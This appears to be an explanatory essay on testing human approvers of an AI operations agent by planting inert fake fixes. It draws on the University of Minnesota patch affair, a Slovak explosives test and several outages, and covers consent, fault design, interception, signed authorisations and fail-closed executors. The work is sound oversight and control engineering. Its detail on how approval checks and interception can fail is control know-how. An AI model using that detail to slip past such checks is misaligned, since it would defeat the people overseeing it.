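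Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* gives the final figures from the Linux Foundation's advisory board. Developers re-reviewed 435 suspect commits and found that 349 were correct and 39 needed repair. Most of the others had already been fixed or no longer mattered. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), there were 85 reviewers. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the buggy code reached the main kernel, but this is true only of the deliberate bugs. The 39 faulty commits were already in the kernel, and the board found no malice behind them.

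The researchers withdrew their paper and apologised. Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* quotes them as acknowledging that it was hurtful to study the community and waste its effort without its knowledge or permission. Some developers thought the kernel community had also gone too far. Machek (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, pointed out that nobody at the university had deceived anyone in 2021 and asked whether the developers owed an apology too. Cook (2021), replying for the advisory board, left that question to Kroah-Hartman but noted that the board had tried to correct the false assumptions about the older patches.

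The same confusion could be dangerous in an approval queue. An AI agent's bad proposals are normally genuine mistakes, like the patch of April 2021. Engineers who discover that someone has been secretly planting fakes may start to assume the agent's real mistakes are tests and stop reporting them. They may also feel they have to recheck everything the agent has proposed. A complete probe register would at least let the shop tell them which proposals were fake. The Minnesota researchers gave the developers a full list only after the ban.

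### What approvers should know and agree to

Both programmes used false names and realistic fakes, but only Houston had permission. Its management approved the tests, the police and the sheriff's office cooperated, and the analysts knew they would receive fakes. Linux developers have since written *Researcher Guidelines*, part of the kernel documentation, which require anyone who experiments on developers to get the explicit agreement of each person involved. Developers have agreed to receive patches sent in good faith, which doesn't include deliberately flawed ones.

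General notice means telling every approver, before the first test, that the queue will sometimes contain fake fixes. The notice should cover how often fakes can appear, who sees the results, how approvers will learn that a fix was fake, and whom to call if one interferes with their work. Approvers can then object or opt out, and they won't have to wonder later whether the organisation is hiding anything else. Employees may find it hard to refuse an employer, so someone other than the approver's manager should keep the opt-out list.

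A general warning probably makes approvers a little more careful, which is good for production but means the test overstates their usual attention, though it's unclear by how much. The laboratories in the American comparison didn't know disguised samples were coming, so their 27-point drop doesn't show what would happen to people who had been warned.

An approver who knew which proposal was fake would simply reject it, so the result is meaningful only if approvers don't know. Other people may need to know. In Houston, the supervisor who assigns fingerprint cases gets a list of the fakes so that no examiner sees the same invented person twice, but the case manager who hands out firearms evidence doesn't get one. At the shop, whoever watches the test has to know. During a minor incident, the person leading the response also has to know, because they could otherwise waste time on the fake or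 repeat its claims to others.

A no-punishment rule makes it safe for approvers to behave normally. Without one, an engineer worried about a bonus could pass every test by rejecting every fix, and customers would wait longer for real repairs. Colleagues might also warn each other when a fake fix appeared. The rule should keep individual results out of appraisals, pay and promotion, but still let the company improve a confusing screen or offer training.

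Houston's promise to handle mistakes like any other quality problem is weaker than this, but crime laboratories have a reason not to rule out discipline. Mock cases can also expose analysts who invent results without testing the evidence, as a Massachusetts chemist did before courts dismissed charges in 36,000 drug cases. The shop might face a milder form of this problem if it found an engineer had written a script to press Approve automatically. If it wants the option of disciplining someone for that, it should say so in the notice, before anyone agrees to take part.

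## Writing a faulty fix that cannot run

Once approvers have agreed to receive fake fixes, the author of each one needs to include a fault that a careful approver can find on the screen. The fix must also change nothing in production if the approver misses the fault.

### Faults an approver can catch

The fault has to be visible in the evidence that comes with the proposal. If approvers could find it only by remembering a setting that a colleague changed last month, the test would measure their memory. The fault also has to get past the automatic checks, or the proposal will never reach an approver. At the shop, four kinds of fault meet both conditions:

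- Wrong target: the fix would change something other than what is failing. The graph shows checkout running out of connections, but the proposal rolls back the search service.
- Stale diagnosis: the evidence was right when the agent collected it but is now out of date. The proposal rolls back checkout because of a graph that ends at 7:10 pm, while the deployment list beside it shows that a colleague already rolled it back at 7:15. A second rollback would install an even older version.
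- Missing precondition: the fix is safe only under a condition that doesn't hold. The proposal switches checkout to a replica, which must be up to date, but this one is 40 minutes behind.
- Excessive scope: the fix is much bigger than the problem. One of the forty checkout servers has run out of memory, and the proposal restarts all forty at once, so nobody can pay until they're back.

If the agent has already made mistakes like these, the author should copy them closely, because the shop most wants its approvers to catch those. An engineer who always checks the target may never look at the age of a graph, so the shop should use all four kinds of fault and count them separately. Separate counts give less precise results, because the team's 120 decisions a year become 30 for each kind. Even if approvers get all 30 right, their true miss rate for that kind could be almost 10%.

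### Confirming that the fix is wrong

The second engineer who checks each proposal should know that it is a fake but not what is wrong with it, and should see it just as the approver will. The engineer writes down whether to reject it and why. If the answer differs from the author's, the author must rewrite the proposal. One of the Minnesota researchers' deliberate bugs turned out not to be a bug, and an independent check might have caught that.

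A fix written to be wrong can also turn out to be right. During a real incident nobody may know the cause yet, and rolling back the search service could help if search is overloading the database that checkout uses. The best faults are wrong whatever the cause. For example, switching to the replica would leave checkout missing 40 minutes of orders no matter why it was slow. Restarting all forty servers is less clearly wrong, because engineers would choose to do that in some outages.

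The evidence must also match what an approver would find by checking it. Suppose the fake gives a delay of 40 minutes, but the shop's dashboard shows the replica one second behind. An approver who looked at the dashboard would have good reason to dismiss the figure and approve the switch, and the shop would record a mistake against an engineer who had checked carefully. The shop can avoid this by using a replica that really is 40 minutes behind. Some companies keep a delayed copy like this to recover data deleted by accident. The second engineer should check the delay again just before the proposal appears.

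### The explosive that flew to Dublin

Airport screeners can practise on X-ray images of weapons, which are harmless, but sniffer dogs need something to smell. On 2 January 2010, Slovak border police at Poprad-Tatry airport hid about 90 grams of RDX, a high explosive, in a passenger's luggage without telling him, to train their dogs under real conditions.

HeraldNet's *Slovak security test ends with explosives on plane* reports that, according to the Slovak interior ministry, the police had attached two packages to his bag, one real and the other a dummy that only smelled like explosive. The dog's handler removed the dummy, left for another job and forgot about the real one. The ministry said that the dog had missed the real package, but the head of the border police said that a dog had found it, according to RTÉ's *Slovakian police apologise over explosives*.

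The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors* describes what happened next. The Slovak police soon realised their mistake and told the pilot, who judged the explosive safe and flew to Dublin anyway. The Slovak airport sent a written message to Servisair, the airline's baggage handler, instead of the authority that runs Dublin airport. On Monday evening the Slovak police phoned the passenger, who looked in his bag and found the explosive. They didn't phone the airport authority until Tuesday morning. Irish police then raided the passenger's flat and arrested him, but released him that afternoon once they were satisfied that he was innocent. Meanwhile, neighbours had to leave their homes, and two streets closed for about an hour, according to RTÉ's *Explosive reached Ireland after failed test*.

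The message to Servisair described a forgotten "sample of explosive material" that was "not dangerous" and "only used for dog training". The Irish Times' *Slovak telex said no threat from explosive* reports that Servisair received hundreds of messages like this every day and that its staff assumed the package held a harmless imitation. They had no way to tell, because the Slovak police sometimes used a real sample and sometimes a dummy, as the interior minister told reporters a month later (Vilikovská, 2010, *Slovak Interior Minister says real explosives no longer used for trainings*). If some of the shop's fake fixes could run in production and others couldn't, an engineer who heard that a proposal was only a test wouldn't know whether to stop it.

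The Slovak ministry maintained that nobody had been in danger because the explosive had no detonator. The lack of a detonator gives some protection, but a senior ordnance expert told the Irish Times that manufacturers rate RDX products as safe only between −5 and 30 °C, according to *Security test exposed people to great danger*. The two governments also disagreed about how many samples there had been, which a complete register would have settled. Irish officials understood that the police had planted nine real samples at two airports, whereas the Slovak account had one real sample and one dummy on a single bag.

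French police had made a similar mistake about six years earlier at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, when they hid nearly 140 grams of explosive in a passenger's suitcase and never recovered it. France then stopped putting explosives in passengers' luggage, and Slovakia banned the use of real samples in luggage after the Dublin flight. Two Slovak ministers and an ambassador also had to apologise to Ireland, according to Oireachtas (2010), the record of the Irish parliament, and Slovakia agreed to compensate the passenger.

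If the handler had forgotten the dummy instead, the electrician would have carried a harmless package to Dublin. The shop should assume that someone will eventually forget a fake fix too, so it should make every one harmless in itself.

### Five ways to make a fix inert

The simplest way is to show the approver a proposal with no command, called a display record here. It has the usual title, explanation and evidence, but its command field is empty. If the approver accepts it and interception fails, the executor has nothing to run.

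A display record can cause harm only if someone or something supplies the missing command. A person might copy the command from the screen. Software might write it, because, as Reid and colleagues explain, the programs around an AI agent's language model turn the model's output into actions. In the AWS setup where a coding tool turns the agent's findings into a software change, the tool needs only those findings, so a display record could still lead to a change. The shop should also test what its executor does with an empty command. HCP Terraform, a hosted service for changing cloud infrastructure, has a mode that automatically runs plans meant to contain no changes, but HashiCorp's *modes and options* warns that the company can't guarantee they will contain none.

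An approver might recognise a display record because the button that normally shows the full command opens an empty window. The automatic check results might also be missing, since the checks had nothing to examine. The author has to fill both gaps with text that looks right.

Another way is to write a complete command for a target that doesn't exist, such as a group of checkout servers in a region where the shop has none. This is safe until the name matches something real. A colleague might create a group with that name, or the executor might pick the closest match. Some tools also create whatever is missing. In Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines, updating a missing object produces a "not found" error, but the widely used "apply" command creates it. The automatic checks would probably reject a missing target before an approver saw it, and exempting fakes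 from those checks could let real mistakes through. An approver may also reject the proposal because the name looks unfamiliar, without noticing the intended fault.

A dry run sends a real command with a marker that makes the system process the change without saving it. Production can still change if any program loses or ignores the marker, or if the processing itself has an effect. Approvers can also easily spot the marker if it appears in the command.

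The fake can also be a valid command that lacks the authorisation the executor requires, such as a digital signature that the pipeline adds to real changes. This is very realistic because nothing on the screen reveals the fake before the approver decides. However, a single faulty check could let the command run and harm production, as could a colleague who tries to help by supplying the missing authorisation. Microsoft's agent gives administrators a button for supplying it. AWS's agent receives temporary credentials as soon as an operator approves an action, so the approver's click would supply the missing authorisation.

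Finally, the shop can send the approved fake to a spare executor that has no production credentials. This can cause harm only if the pipeline sends the command to the real executor by mistake or the spare acquires credentials. The spare can acquire them unnoticed, because programs in the cloud often inherit permissions from the machine they run on. HashiCorp's *Security model* recommends creating temporary credentials for each operation instead of storing permanent ones. The shop could then deny the spare executor permission to request any. The approver sees nothing unusual until after the decision, when the log may show a failed login or the name of an unfamiliar executor.

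A dry run, a missing authorisation and a spare executor each involve a complete, working command that a single marker, check or route keeps out of production. A missing target comes closer to making the proposal itself inert, as long as nobody creates the target. The shop's best choice is a display record that the pipeline sends to the spare executor, because production could change only if something wrote a command and the pipeline delivered it to the wrong place.

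### Why a dry run is weaker than it sounds

Many teams already use dry runs to preview changes, so a dry run is a tempting way to plant a faulty fix. In Kubernetes, a program called the API server receives every request to change the system. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server handles a request marked as a dry run much as it would a real one. The server fills in missing settings, checks the request, and lets other programs alter or reject it, but then returns the finished result without saving it.

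The marker is a parameter called "dryRun" with the value "All". If the parameter is missing or empty, the server makes the change for real, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the feature. A program that drops the parameter would therefore apply the faulty fix. If the server doesn't recognise the value, it returns an error and stops, according to Red Hat's *Authorization APIs*, so a misspelled value would not let the change through.

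The developers knew that the marker could fail. In *Create dry-run query parameter on CREATE/UPDATE/PATCH/DELETE handlers* (May 2018), Pelisse wanted to add it early because older servers that didn't recognise it would carry out dry-run requests as real ones. Pelisse also suggested that the server treat any mention of the marker as a dry run, even "dry-run=false", because mistakenly skipping a change was safer than mistakenly making one. The final design is stricter about the value, but neither version helps if the marker is lost before it reaches the server.

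The other weakness is in admission webhooks, separate programs that the API server calls before it accepts a change. Most only examine or edit the request, but some also change things elsewhere. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* calls these changes side effects and requires webhooks to skip them during a dry run. Each webhook's settings must declare either that it never has side effects or that it has none during a dry run. The server rejects the dry run if this declaration is missing, but it doesn't check whether the declaration is true.

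Suppose the shop has a webhook that opens the firewall between checkout and whichever database a request names. If its developer wrongly declared that it has no side effects, a dry run of the replica switch would open the firewall to the replica. Checkout would still use its old database, but production would have changed. The shop may not know it has such a webhook, because third-party applications can install their own. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives commands that list webhooks.

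A correct refusal causes a different problem, because the error message can reveal to an approver that the fix was never meant to run. In *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a post on a forum run by the software company Elastic, a user shows the error from a webhook that hadn't declared its side effects. The message includes the webhook's name and the words "does not support dry run".

HashiCorp's Terraform, which creates and changes cloud infrastructure, has a similar trap. Its "plan" command lists the changes Terraform would make, and its "apply" command makes them. HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI-driven infrastructure* describes the same sequence for changes by AI agents, with the plan as the proposal. A plan looks like an ideal fake because it describes a change without making it.

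Whether a faulty Terraform plan is safe depends on how the author creates it. By default, Terraform produces a speculative plan, which only describes the changes. With one extra option, it also saves the plan as a file that someone can execute later, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. If this file is passed to the apply command, Terraform treats that as approval and makes every change in the plan, including deletions, without asking for confirmation, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. Any script could therefore run a faulty fix saved this way.

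The hosted service is stricter because, according to HashiCorp, it never applies a saved plan until someone confirms it, and it discards the plan if another change happens first. This protects against stray scripts, but the faulty fix could still run during the test because the approver may well confirm the plan.

Even producing a Terraform plan can do harm, because the plan command, like apply, can run arbitrary code with access to the same settings and credentials. HashiCorp therefore considers permission to plan equivalent to permission to write, from a security perspective. The author can still use Terraform to make a fake look authentic by running a speculative plan in a test environment without production credentials, then copying the printed text into a display record.

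### When the approver copies the command

An approver who believes a faulty fix is correct may paste the command into a terminal instead of pressing Approve, because the pipeline is slow or because they want to watch the output. The command then runs outside the pipeline, which can't intercept it, and uses the approver's own credentials. Kubernetes authorizes a request partly based on the user who sent it and that user's groups, so it may accept a command from the approver that it would refuse from the spare executor.

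If the shop runs checkout on Kubernetes, a realistic proposal might show this line, which gives checkout a new database address:

`kubectl set env deployment/checkout DB_HOST=orders-replica-2`

Pasting the command would send new orders to the delayed replica. The author might try to make it safe by inventing a replica name, such as "orders-replica-9". That could be worse, because Kubernetes would give checkout the address without checking that the database exists, and customers might not be able to pay at all. An invented name makes the command safe only when it replaces the name of the thing the command changes, not the new value.

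So the author could invent the deployment (the name under which Kubernetes runs checkout):

`kubectl set env deployment/checkout-b DB_HOST=orders-replica-2`

This line produces a "not found" error and changes nothing, but a tired engineer may take the "-b" for a typing mistake, delete it and try again. Adding "--dry-run=server" to the original line would make it much safer to paste, but the engineer would see that nothing had changed and might remove the flag to make the fix work.

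A better line contains nothing that the engineer could correct. The shop could write a small tool called "change" that asks the pipeline to run a proposal by its number:

`change run 4821`

For a real proposal, the pipeline looks up the command, confirms that someone has approved it and passes it to the executor. A fake proposal has no command to look up, so the pipeline has nothing to pass to the executor. The tool must never use the engineer's own credentials to change production, and it must not run anything if it can't reach the pipeline.

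This works only if every real proposal uses the same form, because otherwise the fake would stand out. Approvers would see a description of each change instead of the full command, so the test could no longer show whether they notice a fault in the command itself, such as one that rolls back search under a heading about checkout. Engineers also couldn't paste a real fix while the pipeline was down, so the shop would need another emergency procedure. A shop unwilling to change all its proposals should keep fakes with copyable commands on the copied console, disconnected from production. Even with the number, an engineer convinced the replica would help could write the original command from memory.

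### A record for the checkout probe

The shop could plant the replica switch while payments are slightly slow but still going through. Its entry in the probe register might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Probe number | P-17, which appears only in the register |
| Number in the queue | 4821, from the same sequence as real proposals |
| Author | A named database engineer |
| Text on the screen | "Checkout is waiting for its database. Switch it to orders-replica-2." |
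| Evidence on the screen | A current graph of database waiting times, today's deployments, and the line "replica delay: 40 minutes" |
| Kind of fault | Missing precondition |
| Why the fix is wrong | Checkout would lose sight of the last 40 minutes of orders, whatever is making it slow |
| What counts as a catch | A rejection or question that mentions the delay, or another reason that the second engineer accepts |
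| What doesn't count | A rejection for an unrelated reason, such as "no database changes today" |
| Second engineer | A named engineer who found the delay without a hint and will check it again five minutes before planting |
| Stored command | None |
| Command on the screen | `change run 4821` |
| Executor | The spare copy, without production credentials |
| Approver | The on-call engineer, if they haven't opted out or seen a fake in the past month |
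| Observer | A named person who can reach the approver immediately and end the test |
| When it may appear | On a weekday, during a slowdown that costs less than $125 a minute, after 15 minutes of unchanged severity, with no real proposal waiting |
| When to withdraw it | If the slowdown gets worse, a second incident begins, anyone else discusses the fix, or the approver has spent two minutes on it |
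| Expiry | 4 pm the same day, or the end of the incident if that comes first |
| Where it must not appear | The incident chat, the change statistics and the history that the AI agent searches |
| Result | Empty until the test ends, then the decision, the approver's reason and the time spent |

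## Stopping an approved fake before it reaches the executor

Suppose the on-call engineer misses the 40-minute delay and approves proposal 4821. The proposal has no stored command, so nothing should happen even if the pipeline treats it as real. The shop should still have a program intercept the approved proposal, because the author may have left in a working command by mistake and the approver needs to know immediately that the fix was fake.

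### Five places to stop it

The console, the web page with the Approve button, could detect a fake and not pass the approval on. This is the earliest place to stop an approved fake but also the weakest, because the page would need a mark on each fake, which an engineer could find in the page's code, and anyone who approves from a chat message would bypass the page. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for web publishing software, describes a similar gap in a feature for approving an AI agent's actions. One screen checked that the approver had reviewed the latest version of an action, but another lacked the check.

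Every console then sends its decisions to the approval service, a program on the shop's own servers. This is the best place to recognise a fake, because all approvals pass through it and approvers can't see inside it. The service looks up the proposal's number in the probe register and, if the proposal is a fake, records the decision, starts the reveal and sends nothing further. It also has to handle errors safely. In TYPO3's software, the code that recorded approvals caught every error, logged a warning and carried on, so a destructive action could run with no record of who had approved it. If the shop's service handled a failed register lookup the same way, it would pass the fake along.

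Approved changes then wait in a message queue until the executor is ready. The shop can send fakes to a separate queue that only the spare executor reads. However, a queue can deliver a message twice, and a message can wait so long that earlier checks are out of date.

The shop's executor should check each fix again just before running it, because an earlier check may be out of date by then. An outdated check contributed to a large AWS outage in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes programs called Enactors, which update the internet addresses that customers use to reach DynamoDB, a database service. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, but was then unusually delayed. During the delay, a second Enactor installed a newer plan, which the first then overwrote with its old one. A clean-up process deleted the old plan, along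 with every address for the service in the affected region.

The executor is the last program that can reject a fix before the command leaves the pipeline. After that, the only remaining check is the target's access control, the rules by which Kubernetes or the database accepts or rejects a request. Those rules would reject requests from the spare executor, but they don't distinguish fake fixes from real ones, so they would accept either from the real executor.

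Google links the last two stages in its own data centres. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check that runs whenever someone asks Borg, the system that runs Google's software, to start a program. Even if that person has permission to start the program, Borg gives the program its credentials only if its code and settings meet the service's policy.

An AI agent may have further interception points. Microsoft has published a specification with eight, the first of which comes before the agent has read any input. At each point, a policy can allow, warn about, deny or escalate an action. These checks wouldn't necessarily stop a fake written by an engineer, because it may never pass through the agent.

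### Two rules for the executor

The simplest rule for an executor is "run unless marked as a test". Like a dry run, this rule relies on a mark. It fails open, because if any program drops or ignores the mark, the executor runs the fake as a real fix.

The safer rule is to run a fix only if it has a valid authorisation, which fakes never receive. This rule fails closed, so losing an authorisation stops a real fix from running, which is annoying but doesn't put a wrong command into production. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed permissions for AI agents, also fails closed, denying an action if the permission is missing, has expired or carries a signature that the system can't verify.

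The safer rule still depends on a mark if the approval service signs an authorisation for every approved proposal except those it recognises as fakes. The check for the mark has only moved to an earlier stage. If the service misses a fake, it signs a valid authorisation and the executor accepts it.

Authorisation should depend on something only real proposals have. When the AI agent proposes a fix, a separate proposal service can store the command and sign it. The tool that plants fakes has neither the signing key nor permission to store commands. The executor requires two signatures, one from the proposal service and one from the approval service. A fake lacks the first, so the executor rejects it even if the approval service signs it by mistake.

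The console must not show these signatures, or approvers could spot a fake because it lacks one. An engineer with access to the stored commands could still see that 4821 has no signature, so the shop should restrict that access too.

### Tying an approval to exact content

An approval is only useful if it applies to the command that the executor will run, but a person or a faulty program could change the command after the approver clicks. A cryptographic digest guards against this. It is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice changing even one character of the text produces a different code. If the approved command names "orders-replica-2" and the executor receives "orders-replica-3", the digests won't match.

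The digest alone doesn't prove that anyone approved the command, because anyone can calculate it. The approval service therefore signs the digest with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. The executor checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures.

Google Cloud's Binary Authorization product uses this method for new software. Before a deployment, each required signer creates an attestation, a signed record containing the location and digest of the container image (a packaged program). The digest is needed because the same name can later refer to a different image. The signer can be a program or a person, such as a quality tester. If a required attestation is missing, the product blocks the deployment and logs the reason.

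A policy can require several attestations. The example in *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) requires an approved build system, a security scan and a sign-off from testers. An attacker who takes over the scanner still has to get past the other two requirements. Google's internal system launches more than four billion containers a week, so checks like these can evidently keep up with far more changes than an on-call team approves.

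The paper *in-toto* applies the idea to a whole chain of steps. A software project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps and who may perform each one, and whoever performs a step signs a record of it. According to in-toto's *Getting started*, the layout identifies these people or programs by their keys and states which files each step may use and produce. The shop could write a layout with the steps "propose", "check" and "approve", and omit the planting tool's key. A fake would then have no valid record for the "propose" step.

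The signed authorisation for a fix should contain the proposal's number, the command's digest, the target, the approver's name and an expiry time. It should also include a digest of the text on the approver's screen. Approvers at the shop see only a description and `change run 4821`, so a display error could otherwise show them one fix while they authorise another. Standards for this are at an early stage. The IETF draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) specifies human approval as a signature over the exact action.

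*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) tested this kind of protection for AI agents that manage infrastructure. The system refused requests when the tester changed the target or the settings after approval. In another test, the researchers deliberately used a policy that was too permissive, and it authorised a harmful action, which then ran exactly as authorised. A signature can establish which command the shop approved, but not whether the command is a good idea. If a fake contains a working command and receives both signatures, these checks will help it reach the executor unchanged.

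### The interception logic

The shop could divide the work between the approval service and the executor like this:

```
When an approver approves proposal N:
    look up N in the probe register,
        or in a signed copy less than one minute old
    if there is no usable answer:
        hold N and tell the approver that it has not run
    else if N is in the register, even if it has expired:
        record the first decision, start the reveal, stop
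    else if N has no command signed by the proposal service:
        refuse N and raise an alarm
    else:
        sign an authorisation that expires in five minutes
        send N and the authorisation to the executor's queue

When the executor receives N:
    if either signature is missing or invalid: refuse
    if the authorisation has expired: refuse
    if the command or screen text does not match its digest: refuse
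    try to claim N; if an earlier message claimed it: refuse
    run the command
    if no reply arrives: record "unknown" and do not retry
```

The register should keep each fake's entry permanently, even after the fake expires. An engineer may open proposal 4821, a fake, at 3:58 and press Approve at 4:01, a minute after it expires. If the register has deleted the entry, the approval service won't find it and may treat the proposal as real. Expiry should only end the test and remove the proposal from the screen.

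An approval can be duplicated when an engineer double-clicks, a browser resends a request or the queue delivers a message twice. For a fake, the approval service records only the first decision and returns the same response every time. For a real fix, the executor has to claim the proposal's number before running anything. Checking that the number is free and claiming it must be a single operation, or the executor could find it free for both copies of a message and run the fix twice.

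He and Yu tested such claims with up to 128 requests competing for the same permission. They made 6,560 attempts on 82 permissions, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each permission. They ran these tests on one computer and didn't test crashes or loss of contact between the machines that store the claims.

The executor claims the proposal's number rather than a number for each authorisation, because an engineer who clicked twice might receive two valid authorisations for one fix, and each would work once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes this weakness, in which a check for reused tokens misses a fresh token for the same action.

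A lost reply is harder to handle. The executor may have added twenty servers without receiving confirmation, and trying again could add twenty more. He and Yu simulated this with a mock target that made a change and then returned an error. Their system recorded the outcome as unknown and refused a second request, even though that request had a new identifier. The shop's engineer would have to check the servers to see what happened.

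The target can avoid applying a change twice if it recognises an idempotency key, a fixed identifier shared by all requests for the same change. *Agent Mesh* (2026) found that actions an AI agent made up while running led to duplicate changes because nobody could have attached a key in advance. The shop can use the proposal's number as the key.

If the probe register is unreachable, the approval service can't look up 4821. It can instead check a signed copy of the register that is less than a minute old. This avoids both letting fixes through unchecked and holding every real fix during a brief fault. *Mandato* sets a similar limit on its list of cancelled permissions, and denies actions when the list is too old. To make the copy safe to rely on, the planting tool should wait two minutes between registering a fake and showing it, so that any copy less than a minute old includes every fake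 an approver can see.

The register can also give a wrong answer. During AWS's outage, its support site was supposed to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond successfully. The system gave invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The shop's register could let fakes through if someone restored it from an empty backup, because it would then report that nothing is fake. A permanent dummy entry would help, with the approval service treating the register as unreachable whenever an answer doesn't include that entry.

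### How much a second check adds

The value of a second check depends on whether it can fail for the same reason as the first. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the approval service misses one approved fake in 1,000, and the executor wrongly accepts one in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen for one fake in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose both programs recognise fakes by the same flag, and the flag is missing from one fake in 10,000. Whenever it is missing, both checks fail together. The total is the chance of losing the flag plus the small chance that both checks fail while the flag is present:

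1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/9,900

That is about 100 times worse than one in a million. Adding a third check that reads the same flag barely helps, but a third check that doesn't need the flag makes a huge difference:

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that an approved fake gets through |
|---|---|
| One check | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent checks | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two checks that share a flag | 1 in 9,900 |
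| Three checks that share a flag | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two checks that share a flag, and one that doesn't use it | 1 in 9.9 million |

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because lost flags aren't independent. If an update removes the flag, every later fake lacks it until someone notices, which may take weeks because the shop plants so few fakes. Suppose this happens once in ten years and lasts 30 days. The flag is then missing about one day in 120, and the combined checks fail roughly 8,000 times as often as the original one in a million. The shop therefore needs to find broken checks quickly as well as keep them rare.

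Besides sharing a flag, both checks could also fail together because they use the same signing library, rely on the same clock or receive the same faulty update. In AWS's outage, the Enactors ran independently at three sites so that one failure wouldn't stop the others. But after the clean-up deleted the active plan, the shared records were inconsistent, and none of the Enactors could install a new plan until AWS's engineers repaired the records by hand.

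For each pair of checks, the shop should look for any single fault that would disable both. The approval service's check depends on the register, while the executor's depends on the proposal service's signature, so losing the register doesn't disable the executor's check. But if the same engineer can change both programs in one update, that update could disable both checks.

### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

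Facebook lost the connections between its data centres because a bug kept its auditing tool from blocking a dangerous command. According to Facebook (2021), the command ran during routine maintenance on the backbone, the fibre-optic network that links its data centres around the world. The command was meant to assess the backbone's available capacity, but it took down every connection in the network.

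Another safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run servers that translate web names into internet addresses. These servers stop announcing their location to the internet if they can't reach the data centres, because losing contact usually means that their own site has a faulty connection. The rule is sensible when one site is faulty, but this time the whole backbone was down, so all the servers stopped announcing their location at once and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.

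The outage also disabled many of the tools engineers would normally use to repair it. They couldn't reach the data centres remotely, so Facebook sent people there. Strict physical security made it slow to get in and hard to change the equipment. The company considered the extra security worth a slower recovery from a rare outage.

Facebook didn't say in its account how often the audit tool had worked before, or whether any other check examined the command. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, the company had nothing to add. The outage therefore shows how much damage one failed interception can do when it lets a powerful command through, but the shop can't use it to estimate how often an interception step will fail.

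Facebook's case also shows why interception can't replace an inert design. If the shop put a working command in a fake and relied on the approval service to stop it, one bug could send checkout to the delayed replica. An empty display record greatly reduces that risk. Facebook's command was only meant to measure capacity, but that intention didn't help. A fake needs the same caution, even if its author never means it to run.

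### What the checks cost real fixes

Every real fix has to pass the same checks as the fakes, so any delay they add prolongs the incident for the shop's customers. In normal conditions, the cost should be small. If the lookup, signatures and claim together take a tenth of a second, they cost about $8 in an incident that loses $5,000 a minute. The signatures and claim also protect real fixes from tampering and duplication, so only the register lookup exists purely for the tests.

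Wrongly blocked fixes cost more. If the shop approves twenty fixes a week and the checks wrongly block one in 1,000, that is about one a year. If it takes ten minutes to sort out while checkout is down, the shop loses or delays another 300 orders. An authorisation may also expire while a real fix waits in a slow queue. The approver then has to approve the fix again, although a second look is useful if the evidence has changed.

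The checks may also fail during the outage the fix is meant to repair, because they use the same network and databases as everything else. He and Yu acknowledge that their system can't start new actions when its store of permissions is unavailable.

Google had a similar problem on 12 June 2025, when a faulty check made many of its cloud services reject customers' requests. Ventrata, a company whose payment processing was affected, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). A new policy with blank fields spread to every region within seconds and crashed Google's policy-checking program. Google switched off the faulty part within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google decided to make such checks fail open, so requests can continue when one breaks.

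Failing open makes sense for a check on usage limits, where it might let some customers use more than their share. It would be a poor choice for the shop's executor, because it could let an unauthorised command run. The shop can limit the harm of failing closed by giving engineers an emergency override.

Engineers can override Google's internal check, including when the check itself fails. They have to give a reason, and the system alerts the security team and the team that owns the service. The commercial product has a similar "breakglass" option, according to Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust*. It lets software run even if it violates the policy, and logs its use.

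An override is risky when the queue contains fakes. An engineer who thinks the replica switch is a real fix may see that the system has held it, assume the check is broken and override the check. The shop's override should therefore skip the register and the approval service but still require a command signed by the proposal service. A real fix can then run during a register outage, but 4821 can't because it has no command. The observer should also withdraw any fake as soon as the register stops responding, so that the engineer doesn't waste time trying to force it through.

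Before enforcing the new rules, the shop can run them for a few weeks in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked. According to Lees and Chuvakin, Google began this way with Binary Authorization and found existing problems without interrupting production. Google now keeps the logging stage short for new projects, because its staff were spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. The shop should plant no fakes during those weeks, since a check that only logs won't stop one.

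## Telling the approver and returning attention to the real incident

After the approval service stops proposal 4821, production is safe, but the on-call engineer still believes that checkout is moving to another database. The engineer may watch the graphs for an improvement that can't come, or tell customer support that a repair is under way. The shop has to correct that belief within seconds and direct the engineer to the next step in the real incident. Airport X-ray machines have displayed similar corrections since around 2000, and in 2006 the world's busiest airport closed its security checkpoints after one failed to appear.

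### How an airport screener learns that it was a test

Threat image projection (TIP) adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. Real bombs are so rare at checkpoints that screeners become less likely to notice one. TIP gives screeners more weapons to find and tells them whether they found each one. Cormier and Fobes evaluated TIP for the US Federal Aviation Administration in 1996. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which now runs US airport screening, describes TIP in *Threat Image Projection* as daily on-the-job training.

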